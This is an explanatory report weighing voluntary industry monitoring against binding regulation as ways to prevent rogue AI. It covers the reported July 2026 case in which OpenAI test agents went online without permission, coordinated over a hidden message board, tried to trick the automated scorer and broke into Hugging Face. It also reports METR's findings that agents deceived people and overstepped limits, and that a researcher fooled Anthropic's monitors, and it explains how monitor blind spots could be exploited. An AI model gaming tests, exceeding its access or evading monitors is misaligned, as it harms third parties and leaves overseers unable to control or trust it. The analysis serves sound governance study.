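# Whether voluntary industry commitments and monitoring can prevent rogue AI systems, compared with binding regulation

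## What are rogue AI, voluntary commitments, monitoring and binding regulation?

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues goals nobody authorised, in ways its operators have not permitted and may be unable to stop. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised versions of this worry before such systems existed. It became a practical concern in July 2026, when several companies reported that their AI agents had, in the words of the International Bar Association's September 2026 news analysis *Artificial intelligence*, "gone rogue" during tests.

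The companies that build the most capable AI systems already monitor and test them, and publish voluntary commitments about them. People disagree about whether that is enough or whether the law needs to require it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research, describes a wide range of expert opinion. Some experts take seriously the possibility of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Others hold that AI will never be capable enough to cause such outcomes, or that "monitoring mechanisms will identify and prevent dangerous behaviours".

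Most of the argument concerns a few frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In the United States, these are roughly Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

### Rogue AI, misuse and malfunction

A rogue AI system works competently towards something nobody asked for. This differs from misuse, where a person is to blame and the system serves that person's goal, as when a model helps a user write malicious software. It also differs from an ordinary malfunction, such as a chatbot inventing a source or an agent losing its place halfway through a long task. Nobody wants these results, but the system isn't working towards a different result or obstructing attempts to fix it.

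The usual explanation for rogue AI is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system tries to do and what its developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a harmless case. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still find its way around well, but it had learned the wrong goal. The reward used in training can also cause misalignment. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

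A misaligned AI system will not necessarily go rogue. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but sufficient safety measures might also keep a misaligned one under control. The case for company monitoring depends on that possibility. Developers cannot yet guarantee that a model has the goals they intended, so they try to detect and stop it when it acts on different ones.

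The boundary between rogue AI and misuse is a little blurred. A person can instruct a system to escape its controls, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that hijack an agent reading it. Both are misuse as long as the system does what some human told it to do, but the system has gone rogue if it continues beyond those instructions.

Official documents mostly speak of "loss of control" instead. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guide to the EU's AI Act, lists it as one of four systemic risks. The Code's definition, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces, speaks of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Usage elsewhere is unsettled. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) went through the existing definitions, found no consensus that policymakers could work with,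 and proposed a scale of three degrees:

- Deviation does little harm and is easy to end.
- Bounded loss of control does serious harm, but people can end it.
- Strict loss of control does serious harm and is hard to end.

An AI is rogue if it acts without permission, and it can sit anywhere on this scale, including the bottom. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), identifies this feature in that summer's incidents, in which models broke through their boundaries and took actions that no one had specifically authorised.

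The term "rogue AI" leaves out gradual loss of control, in which people hand so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classifies this as accidental loss of control, separate from the adversarial kind, in which a system works to undermine its overseers. Gradual loss may matter just as much, but it involves no system acting without permission, so a company monitoring for unauthorised behaviour would find nothing wrong.

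### Where a rogue AI could start

An AI system could go rogue inside the company that built it. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model, whether or not the public ever gets access to it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model that drove the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an internal research model running under weaker safeguards than the company's products.

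At this stage the developer's own staff and software are nearly the only observers. If the AI breaks into someone else's system, the owner may notice an intruder without knowing what it is. Other outsiders need an invitation from the developer, such as those Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside those companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", or groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. Public authorities seem to have little ability to observe internal deployments themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists the infrastructure for alerting them to internal deployments above regulatory thresholds as work to be done.

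An unreleased model can also misbehave during outside testing, where the tester does the monitoring. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents that took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during one of the institute's own cyber tests.

Many more people can observe a released product. The developer normally still runs the model, so requests and answers pass through computers it controls. It can log them, filter them, cut off a user, and send a fix to everyone at once. Customers see what the agent does with their own files and accounts, often better than the developer can. Independent researchers can also test the product. But there is far more to watch, and nobody can read millions of conversations as they happen. The risk also depends on what customers let the agent access, since an agent that can rent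 cloud computers has opportunities to go rogue that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

The remaining possibility is an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run. The developer can't monitor copies that other people run. Those people can, and a cloud company that rents them computers might notice unusual activity. Users can remove the safeguards with modest effort. Websites that host the weights can take them down, but copies survive elsewhere, and the developer can't recall them or force their owners to install a fix. Researchers are trying to embed identifying marks in the weights, which would help investigators trace a model afterwards, but making the marks survive modification is an open problem.

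In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. OpenAI concluded in its account of the July incident that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as the ones that had broken out. A company's monitoring, however good it becomes, covers only the models that the company runs.

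### What monitoring an AI agent means

Monitoring means using software or staff to watch what a company's own AI systems do, so that the company can notice and stop unauthorised behaviour. With a plain chatbot, this mostly means reading text. An AI agent is harder to monitor because it uses tools, creates files, does things on the web and passes tasks to other agents, with little or no human oversight.

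Suppose a developer sets an agent to repair some software overnight. Before each step, the agent writes out its reasoning, called a "chain of thought". It then issues a command, which runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer with limited access to the outside world. A monitor is generally software, and may itself be an AI model. It can examine the agent's instructions, reasoning and commands, the log-ins and network requests that follow, and even the computations inside the agent's model. If the agent starts collecting passwords that the repair does not require, the monitor can record this, block the command, alert an engineer or shut down the run.

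Some of these responses are much more effective than others. Logs that are read weeks later cannot prevent harm in the meantime. The International Bar Association reports that Anthropic has since built a blocking tool, which scans a model's actions as it works and stops anything that looks like an attempt to escape the test environment. Agents often move too fast for a person to approve every action, and people tend to trust automated systems more than they should. The chain of thought is probably the most informative thing to monitor and also the most fragile, because a model trained to produce innocent-looking reasoning may learn to produce misleading reasoning.

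Before a model's release, testers put it through situations they have devised and try to predict from the results how it will behave later. This is valuable because a bad result can delay the launch before anyone gets hurt. But testers learn only about the situations they thought of. Models also now regularly identify test prompts as tests, which makes good behaviour under test weaker evidence than it used to be. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-replication in systems available up to mid-2025. None scored high on external validity, the degree to which a finding applies to real use.

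Monitoring needs no such extrapolation because it observes the conduct itself, but it can only begin once the conduct has begun. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe cases nobody may be able to detect the incident, trace it or recover from it, so they call monitoring after release necessary but insufficient. In practice, testing and monitoring also happen together. The agents at OpenAI and AISI misbehaved during tests, so tests of capable agents now need monitoring too.

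### Who writes the rule, who checks, who finds out, what it costs

Forms of governance have confusing names and are easier to compare by asking who writes each rule, who checks that companies follow it, who learns of a breach, and what happens to a company that breaks it.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company is not legally required to make or keep. The best-known set dates from July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists eight, from outside testing to labels for AI-generated media, and calls them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which are policies stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Each developer writes its own framework and can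 change it, as Meta did in 2026. Self-regulation is the general name for an industry writing, checking and enforcing its own rules. Under self-regulation, a breach does some damage to a company's reputation, provided that somebody outside hears about it.

In September 2026, six companies and President Trump signed a newer accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that it is not legally binding. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a path towards a self-regulation standard.

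An external auditor changes who checks a company's claims, though how much depends on the auditor. An independent auditor must be outside the company's control and have access to the evidence, and it is hard to meet both conditions at once. METR had unusually deep access in its pilot, including to the models' raw chains of thought. But any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, and METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions.

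Under government-backed self-regulation, industry writes or runs the rules and a public authority can step in when they fail. Plans that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published in the summer of 2026 may be examples. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role. A plan that does not let the government intervene is a voluntary commitment, even if a government body hosts it.

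Binding regulation imposes legal duties that a public authority or court can enforce with penalties or orders. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws for frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Voluntary and binding approaches can overlap, since a law can let a company write its own safety framework but require the company to publish it. A regulated activity can also move to places where the rules do not apply, which is called regulatory leakage.

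The table describes each form as designed. A law with no inspectors behind it may work much like a promise.

| Form | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who learns of a breach | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company, sometimes with a government as host | The company, or an auditor it hires | Whoever the company tells, unless an outsider finds out | Reputation |
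| Government-backed self-regulation | Industry, within limits a public authority accepts | An industry body, with the authority in reserve | The industry body, and the authority if the arrangement works | Industry sanctions, then state intervention |
| Binding regulation | A legislature or regulator | A regulator, a court or an auditor with legal duties | The authority, through compulsory reports or inspections | Fines or orders, possibly a ban on release |

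### Chronology

- July 2023: Several AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- 2025: The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models were involved in the intrusion into Hugging Face.
- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the accord with President Trump. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, give its name as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence; Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses the title Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.
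- By late October 2026: California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws.
- Early December 2026: Three federal bills on frontier AI are on the table, and a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Several developers sign the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten voluntary pledges that LaCasse describes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

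## Why would industry monitoring make a rogue AI unlikely?

The argument from industry monitoring is that frontier developers have the motive and the means to stop their AI systems acting without permission, and that whatever slips past them will probably be small enough to contain. Its defenders don't have to assume that monitoring is perfect. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

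1. A company loses money and reputation if its AI escapes control, so it will pay to prevent that.
2. A company sees its own AI systems better than any outsider can.
3. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so only a few have to watch closely.
4. A rogue AI needs computers to run on, and other people own them.
5. Early failures will be small, and companies will learn from them before larger ones become possible.

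Motive and visibility make it likely that a company catches an unauthorised action. The remaining premises limit the damage when it doesn't.

### Who makes the argument

The economist Robin Hanson set out much of this argument in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), a Quillette essay responding to a petition for a six-month halt to AI research. He wrote that the organisations that supply AI usually "monitor and test AIs in great detail, because that's cheap", and because they are liable for the damage and embarrassment their systems cause. When an AI turns out to have the wrong values, its makers and their customers bear most of the harm, so both have reason to keep checking.

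The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position on engineering grounds in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They give model alignment only a limited role in safety and put more trust in auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and "least privilege", the security rule that a system gets only the access its task requires. They expect market forces to push companies towards such controls: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

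On the day of the September 2026 accord, President Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to Rugaber and colleagues. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions open. Ingham (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that "the market forces are already there". In October, Huang said that AI was "completely in our control" and that stronger containment and monitoring would have prevented every incident so far, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*. Huang has a stake in this, because fast AI development sells Nvidia's chips and more security against rogue agents would sell them too, as Hong (2026) notes in *Nvidia CEO Jensen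 Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*.

Most of these people also want some law, so one can accept all five premises and still want binding rules. Hanson relies on liability, and would extend it to failures that hurt outsiders more than the company, perhaps with compulsory insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor want safety regulation to fill the gaps that markets leave. Huang's position is unclear. He rejected new laws in September, but Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that he backed auditors the same month. In another interview, published in BreakingNews.ie's *Society must change in era of artificial intelligence, says Nvidia boss*, he stressed the need for government regulation and safety standards.

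### A company pays when its AI escapes control

Losing control of an AI is already expensive. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face intrusion, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. In late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which it would have had little reason to do if it expected a failure to cost it nothing.

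This motive is effective only if people learn of a failure and can trace it to the company. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with social media. Waymo, the most cautious of the car companies they discuss, is also the most successful, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise was closing when they wrote. A crash is easy to trace to a company, but the harm done by a social media feed is much harder to attribute, and social media companies have arguably neglected safety. A rogue AI could resemble either case. An agent's break-in at a named company's servers would be like a crash, but if an agent quietly copied passwords and left them unused for months, nobody might ever connect the later damage to its developer. Even the car example involved more than market pressure, since Cruise fell behind largely because regulators revoked its licence.

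A company also can't lose more than it owns, and a serious AI escape could cost other people more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a careless company is big enough, its eventual bankruptcy is little consolation. Hanson proposes compulsory insurance, which would work only for harms that an insurer could afford to cover.

Below that ceiling, companies may still tolerate more failures than other people would. Nolan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the world may have to accept "some bad things happening", including major hacks, in return for AI's benefits. Huang replied that he would accept no such incidents. Altman may be right that the benefits outweigh the harms overall, but OpenAI receives a share of those benefits, while the victims of a hack receive very little.

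Customers may not demand better control either, if they can't see how much they are getting. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors have since proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability lags behind accuracy. An agent that usually gets the right answer can sell well even if it behaves erratically the rest of the time.

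Evidence on this premise could come from insurance prices, from customers who leave after an incident, and from what companies spend on monitoring before one. The most informative evidence would be a company delaying a profitable release because of a warning the public didn't know about. At least one report is discouraging. Duball cites a *New York Times* story that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the July intrusion. Competition makes such warnings harder to heed, because a company that delays a release may lose customers to a rival.

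### The company has the best view of its own systems

Outsiders normally can't see most of what a developer's own monitors can. Trump made a similar point while praising self-policing, telling reporters that it was "very hard" for somebody to come in and "get into these models". Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI deception as an engineering problem in which the developer has several advantages. The developer can examine the system's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and build further defences outside the model.

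They are confident partly because they expect that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. In particular, they predict that AI won't clearly beat trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, singles out these two predictions as ones that events could prove wrong. If the general expectation is wrong, a developer could have complete records of what its AI did and still not understand them.

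Much of the developer's advantage in monitoring its models comes from access, which it can share. Ingham reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside auditors the same access as employees, so that they could test models continuously during development. These auditors would see roughly what the staff see but would not depend on the product's success. The developer's advantage is therefore a good reason to monitor from inside the company, but not all the monitors need to be employees.

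Victims can also see things that a developer can't. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's own AI-assisted detection flagged the July intrusion. The company then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events on its systems.

Someone could test a developer's view by planting unauthorised behaviour among ordinary agent runs, without warning the monitoring team, and counting how much the team catches. Investigators could also record who first noticed each known incident. That would be cheaper but would leave out incidents that nobody noticed.

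### Few developers, and computers that belong to someone else

If only five or six companies can train a dangerous model, only those companies need good monitoring. This holds as long as training stays expensive, nobody steals the trained weights, and other companies stay too far behind to matter. The last condition looks the weakest. Nolan reports that the French developer Mistral trained its recent open-weight model, Large 4, on 4,000 Nvidia chips, which is a small cluster by frontier standards. Followers can cause trouble without catching up with the leaders if they reach the level at which a rogue AI becomes hard to stop, and a company a year behind will get there just a year later. Researchers could test the premise by recording how long open-weight models take to acquire each worrying capability after the first closed model does.

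Hanson expects many organisations to supply many AIs of similar ability, so that when one goes wrong it is a small part of the world and the others can cope. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer decentralisation, and consider concentrated power a bigger problem than AI accidents. With hundreds of developers, each failure matters less than it would with a handful, but the industry is harder to watch and some developers will certainly monitor badly. Defenders of industry monitoring sometimes claim both easy oversight and limited damage from failures, but an industry can't fully have both.

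A rogue AI built on a frontier model would need specialised chips, and the owners of those chips have reason to notice work that nobody is paying for. Owners can also restrict what an agent can access. Huang compares this to the early consumer internet, when visiting a website could infect a computer until browsers began running each site in isolation.

In late September, Nvidia released software built on the same idea. According to Hong, one part, OpenShell, runs an agent in an environment with limited access to files, networks and credentials. Another, Sentry, monitors the agent from separate processors and, according to Nvidia, can quarantine it within milliseconds if it strays. An Nvidia vice president said the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if frontier labs had used it when evaluating their models, but Nvidia has a commercial interest in that claim, and the vice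 president made it already knowing how the attack had worked.

This premise helps least when the rogue AI stays inside its developer's own data centre, where no other owner can notice it. An escaped AI might also pay for its computers with stolen money and so look like an ordinary customer to a cloud company. Controlled experiments could measure how well agents obtain computing power without permission and how long they keep it. Secret cryptocurrency mining on other people's servers is a rough comparison, since investigators can often work out how long the owners took to notice.

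### Early failures will be small

Hanson expects the transition to an economy dominated by AI to take about a decade. In his blog post *AI Risk Again*, he argues that this gives ordinary testing plenty of time to reveal problems. He would leave most work on controls until concrete problems appear, just as people in 1500 could have done little to prepare for the weapons and organisations of the twentieth century. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect problems to surface as organisations adopt the technology. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

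By Hanson's own standard, the time for serious work on controls has probably come. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the 2026 incidents a "warning shot." Someone who trusts industry monitoring can accept that description, because they expect warning shots. They should also expect that the same failure won't recur at other companies, and that later incidents won't get worse even as models become more capable. However, the computer scientist Robin Jia told the Associated Press that the consequences of such incidents "are only going to get greater" as models improve.

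Learning from small failures takes time, and there may be less of it than Hanson assumed in 2023. According to Ingham, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since the summer, and that it could be capable of taking over the "entire internet" within six to twelve months. Huang compares AI with cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. But cars became safer slowly, and manufacturers had to be prompted to improve them. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in the first decades of the automobile, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

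Deception could also prevent the early failures. Hanson acknowledges it is logically possible that an AI would hide its real intentions from its owners until it had become very powerful, but he considers this far from anything in our experience. He noted in 2023 that chatbots were nothing like the self-improving agents with hidden intentions that people feared. The agents of 2026 are closer to that description. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they expect testing to keep up with it.

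Hanson's proposal in *Foom Liability* would strengthen the premise. A "foom" is a sudden explosion in an AI's power, and he suggests that for every such catastrophe there are probably many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. If the law made owners liable for near misses, and more heavily for closer ones, they would work hard to avoid the catastrophe too. But they would also have a reason to conceal near misses, so someone outside the company would need a way to find out about them.

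### How much a good monitor misses

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a million agent runs a day, and that in one of every 100,000 runs the agent attempts something seriously unauthorised, such as copying the model to an outside server. That makes ten attempts a day, or 3,650 a year. A monitor that catches 95% of them misses about 180 a year.

If the company adds a second monitor of the same quality, the benefit depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, the new monitor catches 95% of what the old one missed, and about nine attempts a year get past both. If the new one also misses half of what the old one missed, about 90 get past both. Tested alone, the new monitor catches 95% of attempts in both cases, so the company would discover the difference only by testing it on attempts the old monitor had missed.

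Adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't help much. A third monitor with the same blind spots would still leave about 90 undetected, whereas a single monitor that caught 99% would leave fewer than 40. Blind spots are likely to overlap when two monitors read the same chain of thought, run on the same model or learned from the same past incidents. They should overlap less when one monitor reads the agent's reasoning and another sees only its network traffic.

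False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If this one wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day and nine or ten real ones. When 99 out of 100 alarms are false, engineers may start to dismiss them without much thought.

The example also overstates how well monitoring works, because it treats each miss as chance. In practice, the million runs would come from copies of a few models, which tend to find the same routes, so the 90 missed attempts might all use one gap. If somebody finds that gap, a single fix would close it. But an agent that can guess what the monitors look for will act when they are less likely to catch it, and a catch rate measured on clumsier attempts will then be too high.

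### From a missed action to a lasting one

Most missed actions would have no lasting effect, for example because the run ends or the owner of a server deletes a strange file. To become a serious problem, the system has to keep running, avoid notice and gain access to more computers or money. Defenders of the argument rely mostly on the low odds that a missed action persists and grows. The table continues the invented example with two guesses at those odds.

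| Monitoring | Missed actions a year | If 1 in 100 persists and grows | If 1 in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | About 180 | One every 7 months | One every 55 years |
| Two monitors that share half their blind spots | About 90 | One every 13 months | One every 110 years |
| Two independent monitors | About 9 | One every 11 years | One every 1,100 years |

These figures are for one company. With five such companies, the events would come five times as often.

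In this table, the odds of persistence matter more than the quality of the monitoring. Someone who puts those odds at 1 in 10,000 can be fairly relaxed about a mediocre monitor, while someone who puts them at 1 in 100 should worry even with two good ones. Hanson is relaxed about the risk. He compares the worst failures to military coups, or to managers who steal from a company's owners, which hurt those involved but usually don't threaten the rest of the world. At the end of *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he puts the chance of a sudden takeover by a single AI at "much less than one percent" because it requires many unlikely things at once, including a huge and secret technical leap, a radical change in the AI's goals, and owners who fail to notice. That estimate covers only the most extreme outcome, and it would take far fewer coincidences for a rogue AI to run for six months and do a great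 deal of damage.

It is hard to tell from experience which odds are right. Suppose the company with one monitor somehow learned of all 180 missed actions in a year, and none had persisted. By the usual statistical rule, it could be 95% confident only that the odds were below about 1 in 60. To show they were below 1 in 10,000, it would need some 30,000 harmless misses, which would take more than 160 years. Anyone confident of very low odds today must be relying on a judgement about what a rogue AI would need to survive and how hard those things are for current systems to get. That judgement needs revising with each more capable model.

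## Has company monitoring caught AI systems acting without permission?

Company monitoring has caught AI systems acting without permission many times, but not reliably and not always soon enough to matter. In the most serious known case, the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff and software picked up several warnings over nearly eight weeks while the agents carried on. The best earlier evidence is METR's study of four frontier developers that spring.

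### What METR found in early 2026

METR's assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI agents internally. METR then assessed whether those agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish projects that take human experts days or weeks when the work was easy to check, such as finding flaws in software. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which an agent would need to stay hidden. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

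The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though the monitors varied in quality. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors by posing as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. However, the researcher had planned in notes that the monitors didn't read, and METR concluded that monitors with access to them would have caught the researcher almost immediately. The best models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a real AI would have found it very difficult to hide its planning in the same way if somebody was monitoring its chain of thought.

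METR judged that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Those limits assume that the company has already noticed something and decided that it is urgent. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down "in the coming months", and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

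In its public report, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. Readers therefore can't tell which companies had poor monitors. This matters for self-regulation because a company then loses no customers for having worse monitoring than its rivals.

### Nearly eight weeks of warnings

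AI agents at OpenAI began acting without permission in May, during training runs for several research models. This continued in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended most of these agents to work alone and without internet access. Some of them, given tasks that were probably impossible, looked for ways to cheat and found ways to contact each other and get online.

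OpenAI later invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored, so that they could trick the automated scorer.

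The table gives the record of detection, mostly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | Agents went on using the board through June |
| 27 June | An OpenAI security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
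| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that someone had taken control of an internal service, and opened a security incident | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were online again on 8 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | Hugging Face cut off the intruder and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An OpenAI tool flagged unusual activity on the company's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests, linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its role on 21 July |

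OpenAI's security software detected the activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to a specific test two weeks before the agents first broke into Hugging Face, but they let the test run. When the service failed a week later, the leaders handling the response, who could have stopped the tests, did not know about the message board or why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it in May and again in June.

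OpenAI more or less accepts this. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says in its blog post of the same day that they "should" have.

The alert on 19 July deserves less credit than it first received. It came three days after Hugging Face had gone public and concerned a separate attack by the agents on OpenAI's own systems, although OpenAI (2026) originally wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity "internally". Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents only when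 it contacted Hugging Face again about leaked passwords and keys found in its own investigation.

By then Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence, so it would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI eventually, even without the alert. It had also called in the FBI. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing only after that.

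An OpenAI employee told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The employee said OpenAI always tried to patch the gaps, but nobody could patch everything a creative AI might do. This fits a *New York Times* report, which Duball cites, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier.

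In February, outside safety experts said OpenAI had not applied the misalignment safeguards that its own safety framework required for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that the requirement covered only models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. The agents in July reportedly worked independently for days.

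### What OpenAI had turned off

OpenAI deliberately ran the test without some protections because it wanted to measure the most that its models could do. It left out the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products, the products' standing instructions to stay within bounds, and "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. Some of this is hard to avoid, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try.

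In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that restoring the product's instructions and surrounding software could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Auto-review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

Chain-of-thought monitoring need not affect the test result if the monitor only reads and raises alarms. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its employees' coding agents, but not on these tests. The employee who spoke to Booth said models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. In effect, OpenAI monitored an agent helping an engineer write ordinary software more closely than a group of agents it had instructed to hack with their safeguards removed. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that reading the agents' logs "sounds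 like 101 of agent monitoring".

OpenAI now says that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is believable because the agents were very open in their reasoning. One described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. The agents tried to hide their cheating from the automated scorer, but OpenAI found little evidence that they were also trying to fool human reviewers. Their behavior was easy to detect compared with what people fear from rogue AI.

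The claim is limited because OpenAI improved its monitors after July, when it knew what to look for. The result is therefore a better guide to how they would handle a repeat of the same incident than a new one. An alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

OpenAI also missed a warning sign during training. When it reviewed old records, it found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits systems and that the training process had sometimes rewarded them for it. If OpenAI had been tracking that trend in June, it would have had reason to worry about this model before giving it a hacking test.

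### A failure of monitoring, or a failure to monitor?

Forlini concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, which is hard to dispute for May to July. The alternative reading is that the best monitors were not running, the harm was limited, and OpenAI has since closed the gap. Huang makes a version of this argument, claiming that better containment and monitoring would have prevented every incident so far.

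The second reading seems right about the technology, since there is no good evidence that a well-run chain-of-thought monitor would have missed these agents. But that doesn't much help the case for industry monitoring, which depends on companies having enough reason to use the tools they have. OpenAI had a suitable monitor but left it off, even though its agents had unusual hacking ability and it had experience of earlier escapes.

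Cost and haste are the likely explanations. OpenAI has since accepted a 20% increase in computing for new safety monitoring, according to The Next Web, which gives some idea of how much computing it takes to watch agents thoroughly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, blamed the incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic on the companies moving too fast to do things well.

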